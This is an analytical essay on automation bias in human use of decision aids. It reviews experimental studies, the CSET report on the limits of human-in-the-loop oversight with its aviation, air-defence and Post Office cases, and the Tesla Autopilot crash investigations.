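# Automation bias in AI-assisted military decisions, with cases from roads, cockpits and air defence

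## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability and the available evidence warrant. A pilot shows automation bias if he shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire warning, even though the engine's instruments read normal. So does a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis after a computer program suggests a wrong one. Psychologists began to study the tendency in aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, personnel offices and other places where people make decisions with advice from a machine.

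Armed forces have taken an interest in automation bias because they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe how the United States has used such software to speed up targeting in the war against Iran, and add that evidence on how militaries work with AI remains limited. The worry is that an officer who approves whatever the software proposes is no safeguard against its mistakes. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because a person may cause a disaster by following a machine when nothing at hand showed that it was wrong, or when following it was the best policy and this was one of the times it failed. People also cause disasters by ignoring machines that were right.

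### The terms

The usual account of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who proposed in 1996 that people use a machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement", a shortcut that saves them from searching through the evidence themselves. The idea rested on an earlier observation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

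Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a driver whose blind-spot light stays off changes lanes without looking over their shoulder and hits a motorcycle. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction or recommendation from the automation, as when a driver follows a navigation arrow into a street marked no entry.

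Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. Parents who checked on their sleeping baby every half hour during their first week with a baby monitor may have stopped checking by the third month. This is complacency even if it never leads to an error.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. For example, a baker sees a forecasting program badly overestimate one Saturday's sales, goes back to ordering flour by feel, and over the year throws away more bread than he would have by following the program. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms and may simply use them well. This is called calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task. A writer with calibrated trust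 in a spelling checker relies on it for typing errors and overrules it on surnames.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. For example, a bank's software may flag a card payment as probable fraud and leave a clerk to decide whether to block it. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. A banking app, for instance, may not send a transfer until the customer presses "confirm", but the customer can press it without rereading the account number. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident or error.

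Automation bias requires some evidence against the machine, a condition that Jovchevski and colleagues treat as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if there is no contrary sign anywhere. The evidence must also be accessible, which they take to mean that a person with the expertise the role requires could, with proper effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. A reading does not count if the display's design or the press of other work means that an operator could reach it only with unreasonable difficulty.

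Psychologists disagree about the mental cause of these errors. Skitka and Mosier attribute them mainly to people saving effort, while Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in an influential 2010 account, attribute them to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both explanations. They call automation bias weak when the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when the person has looked at it but follows the machine anyway.

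An experiment by Klingbeil and others (2024) seems to have produced the strong form of automation bias. Players in a trust game first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. An expert's advice made no significant difference.

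### The 1999 flight experiment

To test whether a machine's help makes people less watchful, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, on the same events. The error rate of people with the aid would not have been enough, because they might have missed the same things without it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates each did a simplified flight task on a personal computer. They continuously used a joystick to keep a moving target circle lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. They also watched a map and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a waypoint. In addition, they monitored four gauges. When a gauge's needle entered a red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset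 button if three gauges went red together.

Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed messages in a corner of the screen announcing events and recommending a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid might miss events or give faulty directions, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. So the students could see the more reliable source and knew to believe it if the two disagreed.

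Each student went through eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 of these correctly. It failed to report six events, which allowed omission errors. On the other six, it gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted, which allowed commission errors.

Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%) without the aid and 2.44 of the same six (41%) with it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

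People usually quote these numbers, but Skitka's averages also show how the aid affected responses to the other 88 events. The table gives the average number of correct responses; the figures for the two groups of six come from subtraction.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
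| Aid gave a wrong direction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid gained its users about eleven events where it worked and cost them about six where it failed. Over the whole session they did better with it. The abstract of the 1999 article nonetheless reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed and false of the total. (Skitka's NASA report has a small slip of its own. It puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, whereas 2.44 misses out of six leave 59%.)

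When asked, the students underrated the machine. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. This fits the explanation that people rely on an aid to save effort better than the explanation that they trust it too much. Skitka also found that students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which again fits the effort explanation better.

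The experiment has limits. The subjects were students earning course credit, the part-task took only a few minutes to learn, and no lives were at stake. The figure for commission errors has no direct comparison group, because students without an aid had no wrong directions to follow. The joystick also kept everyone's hands and eyes busy, so ordinary distraction might explain the effect.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research from healthcare and from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. They found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which checking the machine's answer was laborious. This partly answers the suspicion that the bias depends on handling several tasks at once. They also found that the literature was fragmented and that few studies included a control condition.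 The 1999 design did include one, which makes it more valuable than its student subjects might suggest.

Professional pilots seem to do no better than the students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. The system then gave a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

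In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots of highly automated aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which may help to explain the mismatch. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors.

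Asking people is therefore a poor way to measure automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes further evidence from a crossover study by Ong and others, in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Some researchers measure automation bias by observing behaviour. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, used time, clicks and pages visited as signs of how thoroughly people checked the system's output. These measures do not always agree. On one task, participants told about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of information, compared with 234 in the control group, but clicked more often there. It is unclear whether they were checking less or checking more efficiently, and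 results varied very widely within each group.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

A piece of advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Justified reliance | Lost benefit; algorithm aversion if it is a habit |
| **Advice wrong** | Commission error | Justified override |

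The absence of an alert fits the same scheme if read as advice to do nothing. Someone who follows that advice when it is wrong makes an omission error.

Accidents draw attention to the lower left cell. Judging whether someone relies on a machine too much takes all four, and a worked example shows why. Suppose an air-defence analyst has to label 1,000 tracks as friend or enemy. (A track is a detected object, such as an aircraft, that an air-defence system follows and labels.) Working alone, the analyst is right on 80% of them. A decision aid is right on 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a track which fools the aid is no more likely than any other to fool the analyst. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

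| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Analyst wrong** | 180 | 20 |

An analyst who ignores the aid makes 180 + 20 = 200 errors, while one who always follows it makes 80 + 20 = 100. Always following the aid is therefore the rational policy if the only alternative is never following it.

To do better, the analyst must override the aid on some of the 80 tracks where only the analyst is right, without overriding it on the 180 where only the aid is right. Because there are two possible labels, these 260 tracks are the only ones on which the analyst and the aid disagree, and the aid is right on 69% of them. Disagreement alone is therefore a reason to side with the aid.

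If the analyst overrides a fraction *a* of the 80 and a fraction *b* of the 180, the number of errors is

100 − 80*a* + 180*b*.

The error total is below the aid's own 100 only if *a* is more than 2.25 times *b*. An analyst who overrides the aid at random, on half the disagreements of each kind, makes 150 errors, 50 more than the aid alone. One who overrides 60 of the 80 disagreements where the aid is wrong, and only 30 of the 180 where it is right, makes 70. An analyst who overrides all of the 80 and none of the 180 makes 20 errors, on the tracks that both get wrong. Whether the analyst reduces errors therefore depends on having further information, perhaps a radio call or a flight schedule, that separates the 80 from the 180.

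The example simplifies in two ways that matter for air defence. First, it assumes that the analyst and the aid make errors independently, although a faulty transponder may mislead both. In the extreme case, the analyst is wrong on every track that the aid gets wrong. The 80 then fall to zero, and even a vigilant analyst can't do better than follow the aid. Second, the example treats all errors as equally bad. If mistaking a friend for an enemy ends in a missile launch, it may be worth making many needless checks of "enemy" labels to catch a few wrong ones.

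Working backwards from accidents can make reasonable reliance on an aid look like automation bias. If the analyst always follows the aid and an inquiry examines only the 100 errors, it will find that in 80 of them his own reading was right and he gave it up for the machine's. Those 80 cases don't show by themselves that he relied on the aid too much, because the inquiry has not seen the 180 tracks on which he also gave up his own reading and was right to do so. The answer depends on whether he had a usable sign, at the time, of which group a track belonged to. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify in reasonable time.

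Some studies report enough to fill in part of the table. In an experiment by Rosbach and others (2025), which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted a suggestion that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Automation bias in this sense affected 7% of the assisted estimates, and switching did more harm than good. To judge whether the experts trusted the AI too much overall, we would also want to know how often they rejected its suggestions and whether they were right to do so.

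In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell and others gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. When the system's advice was incorrect, omission errors in the simpler scenarios rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. When the system correctly flagged a prescribing error, the students made far fewer errors.

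### Why a steadily accurate aid produces more bias

Better machines may not cure automation bias. Lyell and Coiera report in their review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin discuss this finding in their work on cadets.

The likely reason is that people learn from experience whether checking is worth the effort. When an aid is consistently accurate, each check confirms what the screen already showed, so users reasonably conclude that checking wastes time and attention, and they are no longer doing it when a rare error comes. Users of an aid whose accuracy varies are regularly reminded that it can fail, and they stay in practice at catching its errors. Skitka and her colleagues wrote, in a line that Aviation Today quotes, that "most people will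 take the road of least cognitive effort", and a reliable aid makes that easier to do.

A more accurate machine can increase automation bias and still reduce accidents. In an invented example, one aid errs on 100 tracks in 1,000, and its wary user catches half of the errors, so 50 get through. A better aid errs on only 10 in 1,000, and its trusting user catches one, so nine get through. The share of machine errors that the user misses has risen from 50% to 90%, but the number of bad outcomes has fallen by more than four fifths. The user has still become a weaker safeguard, so planners who count on operators to catch the last few errors will overestimate what they can do. This matters a good deal if those errors include the worst ones.

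Kahn and colleagues conclude more broadly that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, but the comparison they quote does not quite establish it. An aid that varies between high and low accuracy is both less consistent and less accurate on average than one that is always highly accurate, and either difference could be what keeps people alert.

### Does the concept explain anything?

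Some safety researchers think that words like "complacency" only appear to explain accidents. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made complacency their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion used as if it were a scientific one. They argue that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking it down into things that can be measured, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

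The first two complaints combine in a circular argument familiar from accident reports, in which the crew missed the fault because they were complacent, and are judged complacent because they missed the fault. No evidence could count against this explanation, and it gives a designer or an instructor nothing to change. The number of labels does not help. Alberdi et al. (2009) list five for roughly the same problem: automation bias, complacency, over-reliance, automation dependence and computer-induced confirmation bias.

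Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of three related concepts: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts and that researchers can tie each one to measurements. If an investigator can measure trust or workload separately from the outcome, using it to explain that outcome is no longer circular.

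Complacency was not one of the three, so the reply applies to it only by analogy. I think the reply succeeds for automation bias as a laboratory finding, and the 1999 experiment illustrates why. Skitka and colleagues compared two groups on identical events, and the groups could have missed the same number but did not. That difference is evidence of the aid's effect, and relabelling errors could not have produced it.

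An accident is a different matter. It has no control group. The investigator knows how it ended, and the person at the controls may be dead, or may remember cues that were never there. In this setting the objection of Dekker and Hollnagel keeps most of its force, and "automation bias" should be a conclusion that the facts of a case could have refuted. Four questions make it one:

1. What did the machine display or recommend, or did it give no alert?
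2. Was that output right?
3. What contrary evidence did the person have at hand, in a form and at a time that allowed its use?
4. Did the person follow the machine?

Automation bias is a possible explanation only if the output was wrong, usable evidence contradicted it, and the person followed it anyway. The simulated engine fire meets all three conditions because the message was false, five other indicators were available, and the pilots shut the engine down. Without the other indicators, the same action would count as a failure of the warning system. If the message had been true and the pilots had ignored it, the error would be classed as algorithm aversion, or perhaps as ordinary confusion that had little to do with trust.

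The third question will usually be the hardest, because evidence that looks plain on a diagram in a report may have been one reading among dozens, on a screen that nobody had time to open. The fourth is also difficult, because people follow machines for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that software for predicting offenders' behaviour was particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A soldier under orders to accept a system's classification may be in a similar position. The four questions can therefore rule out automation bias more firmly than they can confirm it.

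## The CSET report on AI safety and automation bias

Much of the advice on using AI safely relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In a November 2024 CSET report subtitled *The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, Kahn and colleagues explained why that may not work.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* argues that a person can correct an AI system only if they notice that it has gone wrong. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice, because they watch both the system and the task less closely and leave more to the system than it can handle. The strength of the bias depends on the user, the system's design and the organisation that deploys it. The report calls the problem "tractable" because people can intervene in all three. It concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors, and that properly calibrating both technical and human fail-safes offers the best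 chance of reducing the risks.

A single accident under human supervision is enough to prove the report's claim that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. It takes much more evidence to support the claims about what causes automation bias and what would reduce it.

The CSET report also uses "automation bias" more loosely than Jovchevski and colleagues do. It counts reduced vigilance as a sign of the bias, and mentions people who favour the machine despite contradictory evidence only as severe cases. By the report's usage, an accident can therefore qualify even if the person had no usable sign that the machine was wrong.

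### Three levels and their cases

Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into three levels and give each level a case study.

| Level | What affects the bias | Case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge, experience and familiarity with the technology; trust and confidence in oneself and in the system | Tesla's driver assistance |
| Technical design | Overall design, user interface and the feedback that the system gives | Airbus and Boeing airliners |
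| Organisation | Training, processes and policies | The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, both air-defence systems |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses cars as its user-level case because drivers mostly teach themselves. People often get driver-assistance features by replacing an old car or through a software update that comes with written notes, and nobody tests the driver in either case. Drivers then base their beliefs about the car on personal experience, and the report cites research suggesting that people with only a little familiarity with a technology can become overconfident about it.

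Airline pilots, by contrast, train for years and work under close monitoring, so if they still misjudge their automation, cockpit design becomes a more likely cause. Airbus and Boeing are also useful to compare, since Airbus sets limits that the pilot cannot exceed and Boeing lets the pilot override them. For the organisational level, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses the military because it has a great deal of control over its users. The Army and the Navy operate very similar air-defence systems, but the Army's policies favoured the system's decisions and the Navy's favoured those of its sailors.

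The selection of cases is sensible. Ignorance is less likely to explain a pilot's mistake than a driver's, and a difference in equipment can't easily explain why soldiers and sailors treated similar machines differently.

The levels are harder to separate than the table suggests, though. The Tesla case illustrates the user level, but the US road-safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In the Airbus case, French accident investigators remarked that people's behaviour in an accident often reflects the culture and organisation of their work. The overlap matters because Kahn and colleagues derive one recommendation from each case. If the Tesla crashes are mainly a design problem, teaching drivers more about their cars may not prevent many of them.

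### The Post Office prosecutions

Kahn and colleagues also describe, in a box near the start, a British scandal that involved no AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never occurred, and the Post Office prosecuted the postmasters who ran the branches for theft, fraud and false accounting. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736 and attribute the scandal partly to automation bias and "the myth of 'infallible systems'", since users accepted the software's errors and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were criminals.

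The number is probably too low. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, estimated in its first volume that UK courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence.

It is less clear whether these people were victims of automation bias. Horizon's output was often wrong, although the inquiry accepts that some shortfalls came from real mistakes in the branches. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that the software could produce false losses, and postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had it. Even so, the Post Office kept treating the figures as reliable, which so far looks like a very large commission error.

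But Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that Horizon could be wrong, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Automation bias does not explain the conduct of anyone who knew that Horizon made mistakes and assured a court that it didn't, but it remains a possible explanation for employees who should have known and did not. Williams left the detailed evidence on who knew what for later volumes. In July 2026, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that these were still some months from completion.

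The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English law presumes a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A judge who applied this presumption was following a legal rule, whatever he privately thought of computers. He was also usually looking at losses from a single branch, for which theft might well have been a reasonable explanation. The best evidence against Horizon was that so many branches reported the same trouble, but using it required seeing the cases together, which the Post Office was in a position to do.

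It also seems to have made the pattern harder for others to see. Researchers at the University of Bath identified four barriers that kept sub-postmasters from speaking out, and three of them concerned the Post Office and its management. Kahn and colleagues quote one of these researchers, who called the affair "a scandal about the gross failure of management". That describes the affair better than automation bias does, at least for the employees who knew.

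### The recommendations

The authors make three recommendations, one for each level, and call them "a starting point".

- "Create and maintain qualification standards for user understanding." Developers and vendors must invest in communicating clearly about their systems. Organisations and governments may need to make users qualify, or qualify again, in a way that suits the technology and its use.
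- Value and enforce consistent design philosophies that account for human factors, especially in systems that are likely to receive upgrades. Designers who depart from a philosophy should justify the departure and make it clear to existing users. Where possible, they should develop common criteria and standards, and communicate them through an organisation's policy or an industry standard.
- Design organisational policies for autonomous systems that fit both what the technology can do and what the organisation wants from it. Review these policies regularly and update them as the technology changes. Organisations should also look for ways to borrow from "high-reliability organisations", a term that researchers first applied to aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous work with few serious accidents.

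These recommendations are sensible but very general. Kahn and colleagues do not specify what users must demonstrate to qualify, how often an organisation should review its policies, or how an outsider could tell whether it had done so properly. CSET's *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”* is even vaguer. It keeps the qualification standards for users but omits the vendors' duty to communicate clearly, so a policymaker who reads only the summary could conclude that the problem lies mostly with users.

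It is also uncertain how much a better understanding would help. The pilots who fell for the false fire warning in the simulator answered correctly on a questionnaire afterwards, so they would presumably have passed a written test on the subject.

Consistent design may reduce confusion more than it reduces over-trust. The CSET report accepts that neither Airbus's philosophy nor Boeing's is inherently better, and mainly recommends that manufacturers apply whichever they choose consistently and explain any exceptions. This should help pilots predict what the aircraft will do, but it gives them no particular reason to check whether its actions are correct.

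### What a set of accidents can establish

All the main cases involve accidents, and Kahn and colleagues have no comparison group of similar situations that ended well. Suppose that 60 out of 100 drivers who crashed while using driver assistance had misunderstood what it could do. Whether this is evidence that misunderstanding causes crashes depends on how many drivers who never crashed had also misunderstood it, which a study of crashes alone can't measure. If that figure were also 60%, drivers who misunderstood the system would have crashed no more often than those who understood it, and if it were 80%, they would have crashed less often.

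The missing cases also include those in which people were right to accept or overrule a machine, since these seldom lead to an investigation. Kahn and colleagues mention that automation has made flying safer overall and that Patriot and Aegis have a reputation as successful defensive systems, but they don't estimate how often the people in charge caught the machines' errors. We would need that estimate to judge how good a safeguard a human in the loop usually is.

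A case study can still show, step by step, how an accident happened, and that a certain kind of failure is possible. That is enough to support the report's conclusion about the human in the loop, but not to show that, say, a lack of qualifications makes drivers rely on their cars too much, or that requiring qualifications would stop them.

The Army and Navy cases come closest to a proper comparison. If organisations shape how people use automation, we would expect soldiers whose doctrine favours the machine to follow it when it is wrong, and sailors whose doctrine favours human decisions to reject it when it is right. The CSET report describes this pattern in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988. But the comparison rests on a handful of incidents 15 years apart, in different wars, on land and at sea, and any of these differences might also explain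 the result. Without knowing how many aircraft each service identified correctly, we can't say which policy led to fewer mistakes.

The Vincennes case is also not a case of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues themselves describe it as a bias against the automation, and add in an endnote that researchers have found other sources of error, including the design of the Aegis display and confirmation bias (the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations). The case still supports their conclusion, since a person who wrongly rejects a machine's output is no better a safeguard than one who wrongly accepts it. But it complicates the remedy, because simply teaching people to be more suspicious of machines may prevent some accidents like the Patriot ones but cause more like the Vincennes. The airliner case raises a similar difficulty. Boeing had not properly explained the new software on the 737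 MAX to pilots, so they can hardly have trusted it too much.

Kahn and colleagues write that time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress can make automation bias worse or better, but they exclude these factors as "beyond the scope of this paper". This is a large omission, since the same factors recur in their explanations, which mention the extreme stress of the Vincennes crew, the very short time Patriot operators have to decide about a ballistic missile, and the flurry of alerts in the cockpit of Air France Flight 447. Time and workload also determine whether an operator could have used the contrary evidence, and training or consistent design won't change that unless it saves the operator time.

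Most of the machines in the report are not what people now mean by AI. Patriot and Aegis can identify aircraft automatically by their speed, location and radio signals, using criteria that people set in advance and that an operator can learn. It is often much harder to tell why a system trained on data has produced a particular answer. That could worsen automation bias by making errors harder to spot, or it could make users more cautious. The older cases are good evidence that people can defer to a machine without understanding it, but weaker evidence of how often people will do so with newer machines or which remedies will help.

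### Kahn's 2025 essay on cognitive offloading

The 2024 report says at the end that people in the loop must learn when and how to "cognitively offload" tasks to AI, which means letting the machine do some of their thinking. Lauren Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) takes this as its main subject. It argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, and sometimes rely on it too much, rather than from the technology itself.

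Kahn regards offloading as neither new nor bad. In the Second World War, bombardiers used a mechanical bombsight to calculate when to release their bombs. By the Vietnam War, operators could mark a target with a laser, and by the late 1990s they could enter coordinates and leave the guidance to satellite navigation. Each step took some work away from the operator, and software that recognises targets by itself would do the same. She hopes that AI will leave people more time for larger decisions, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war.

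The 2024 report presented a human in the loop as an insufficient safeguard. Kahn now adds that requiring one can do harm. The requirement gives "a false sense of security" and may put work back on people already under stress, which makes accidents more likely. Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, the pilot should try to "remain out of the loop" but closely monitor the launch.

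This is a good example of calibrated trust, and it shows that more human control is not always safer. It is less clear how far the example applies to choosing targets. Engineers understand the physics of a catapult launch very well, each launch resembles the last, and everyone on deck can see within seconds whether it has worked. An officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn whether the software was right about who was inside. The Navy can therefore have good grounds for trusting the flight computer, while an army may not have such grounds for trusting a targeting system.

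Kahn defends the US policy of requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders and operators accountable without making them control every step by hand. She also notes that automation bias now appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a US-led set of non-binding commitments, and in the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

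She is fairly optimistic that armed forces could manage automation bias better than companies do, because they can test their systems thoroughly and control their users through doctrine and training. Armies do have more control over their soldiers than a carmaker has over its customers, but they can also use it to drill automation bias into them. By Kahn and colleagues' own account, the US Army did roughly this with its Patriot crews.

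## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stop watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot, the subject of Kahn and colleagues' user-level case, has two main components. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver has set, slows the car behind slower vehicles, and speeds it up again when the road ahead is clear.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and Autopilot is at Level 2. At this level, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. A Level 2 driver has to notice whatever the car misses and be ready to take over at any moment, often without warning.

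Autopilot steers and accelerates without anyone's approval, so the driver is not quite a human in the loop as defined earlier. He can override it, but it continues if he does nothing.

### The 2016 crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Brown had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. He raised the cruise-control speed to 74 mph, nine above the limit, and did not touch the controls again. The oncoming truck then turned left across his side of the highway. The car hit the trailer 1 minute 51 seconds after his last input, without braking or swerving.

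The afternoon was clear, and the road was straight and dry. Once Brown's car reached the top of a slight rise, the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. A witness saw his car come over the rise before the truck began its turn, so Brown had less time than that to see the truck crossing. Jalopnik's *No Evidence Driver In Fatal Tesla Crash Was Watching A DVD* quotes an account that he had seven seconds to brake or steer.

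Autopilot never detected the truck, so the car kept its speed, gave no collision warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Tesla had not designed these systems to recognise crossing traffic, so nothing had malfunctioned. The NTSB describes a design limit that other manufacturers' emergency brakes shared at the time. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, which makes the failure sound like a chance effect of the light.

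The car's warnings depended on whether it sensed Brown's hands on the wheel. When it had not sensed them for some time (between one and five minutes at highway speed), it displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel". If he still did not respond, it would sound a chime, then a louder chime, and eventually slow to a stop. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence. On this trip, the message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the louder chime never did. The car sensed his hands seven times, for 25 seconds in all, or less than four seconds each time on average. Brown seems to have responded once to the message and six times to the first chime. It would be more accurate to say that he did the minimum needed to silence the alerts than that he ignored multiple alerts, as Kahn and colleagues say.

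Kahn and colleagues also say that investigations found Brown had been watching a film, but the NTSB made no such finding. They cite an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. One of the reports filed there is AOL's *Tesla owner was watching 'Harry Potter' during autopilot crash, says truck driver* (2016). The truck driver, whom the Florida Highway Patrol later cited for failing to yield, had an obvious reason to say Brown was inattentive. According to Fortune (2016), the truck driver's lawyer said a second witness had seen a DVD player running after the crash, but the lawyer could not verify the story.

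Police found a DVD player and a laptop in the car. A police sergeant quoted in the AI Incident Database said that neither was running after the crash, and that investigators could not determine whether Brown had been using them when it happened. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using any of his devices, though damage made its examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive. The claim about the film comes from an interested witness and is unsupported, although nobody has disproved it.

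The crash was an omission error by the four questions set out earlier. The car gave no alert about the truck when one was needed, the truck was in plain view for several seconds, and Brown did not act. It is harder to establish that he failed to act because he was relying on the car. The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation", and added that Autopilot's design had permitted that inattention. Yet the NTSB also concluded in the same report that it could not determine the reason for his inattention. These findings can both be true if investigators knew why he felt able to stop watching the road but not what he was doing instead.

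Their evidence for overreliance is how he drove throughout the trip. At one point the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for nearly six minutes, and no one could safely take their hands off the wheel of an ordinary car for that long at that speed. But a driver with his hands off the wheel may still be watching the road, and drivers without automation also fail to see trucks, so overreliance is the most likely explanation for the crash but not a certain one.

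### NHTSA's investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened its own inquiry in June 2016 and closed it the following January without identifying a defect. Tesla had meanwhile shortened the wait before the first warning and programmed Autosteer to switch off for up to an hour after three warnings.

The NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent systems like Autopilot from operating on roads they were not designed for, and that they find a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing their hands on the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a later crash, in March 2019, in which another Tesla drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof.

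In 2021 NHTSA opened a new inquiry after a series of crashes involving emergency vehicles, and in June 2022 it expanded this into investigation EA22002. Before NHTSA closed it, staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 (NHTSA, 2024). They set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
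|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA judged that foreseeable misuse by the driver had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

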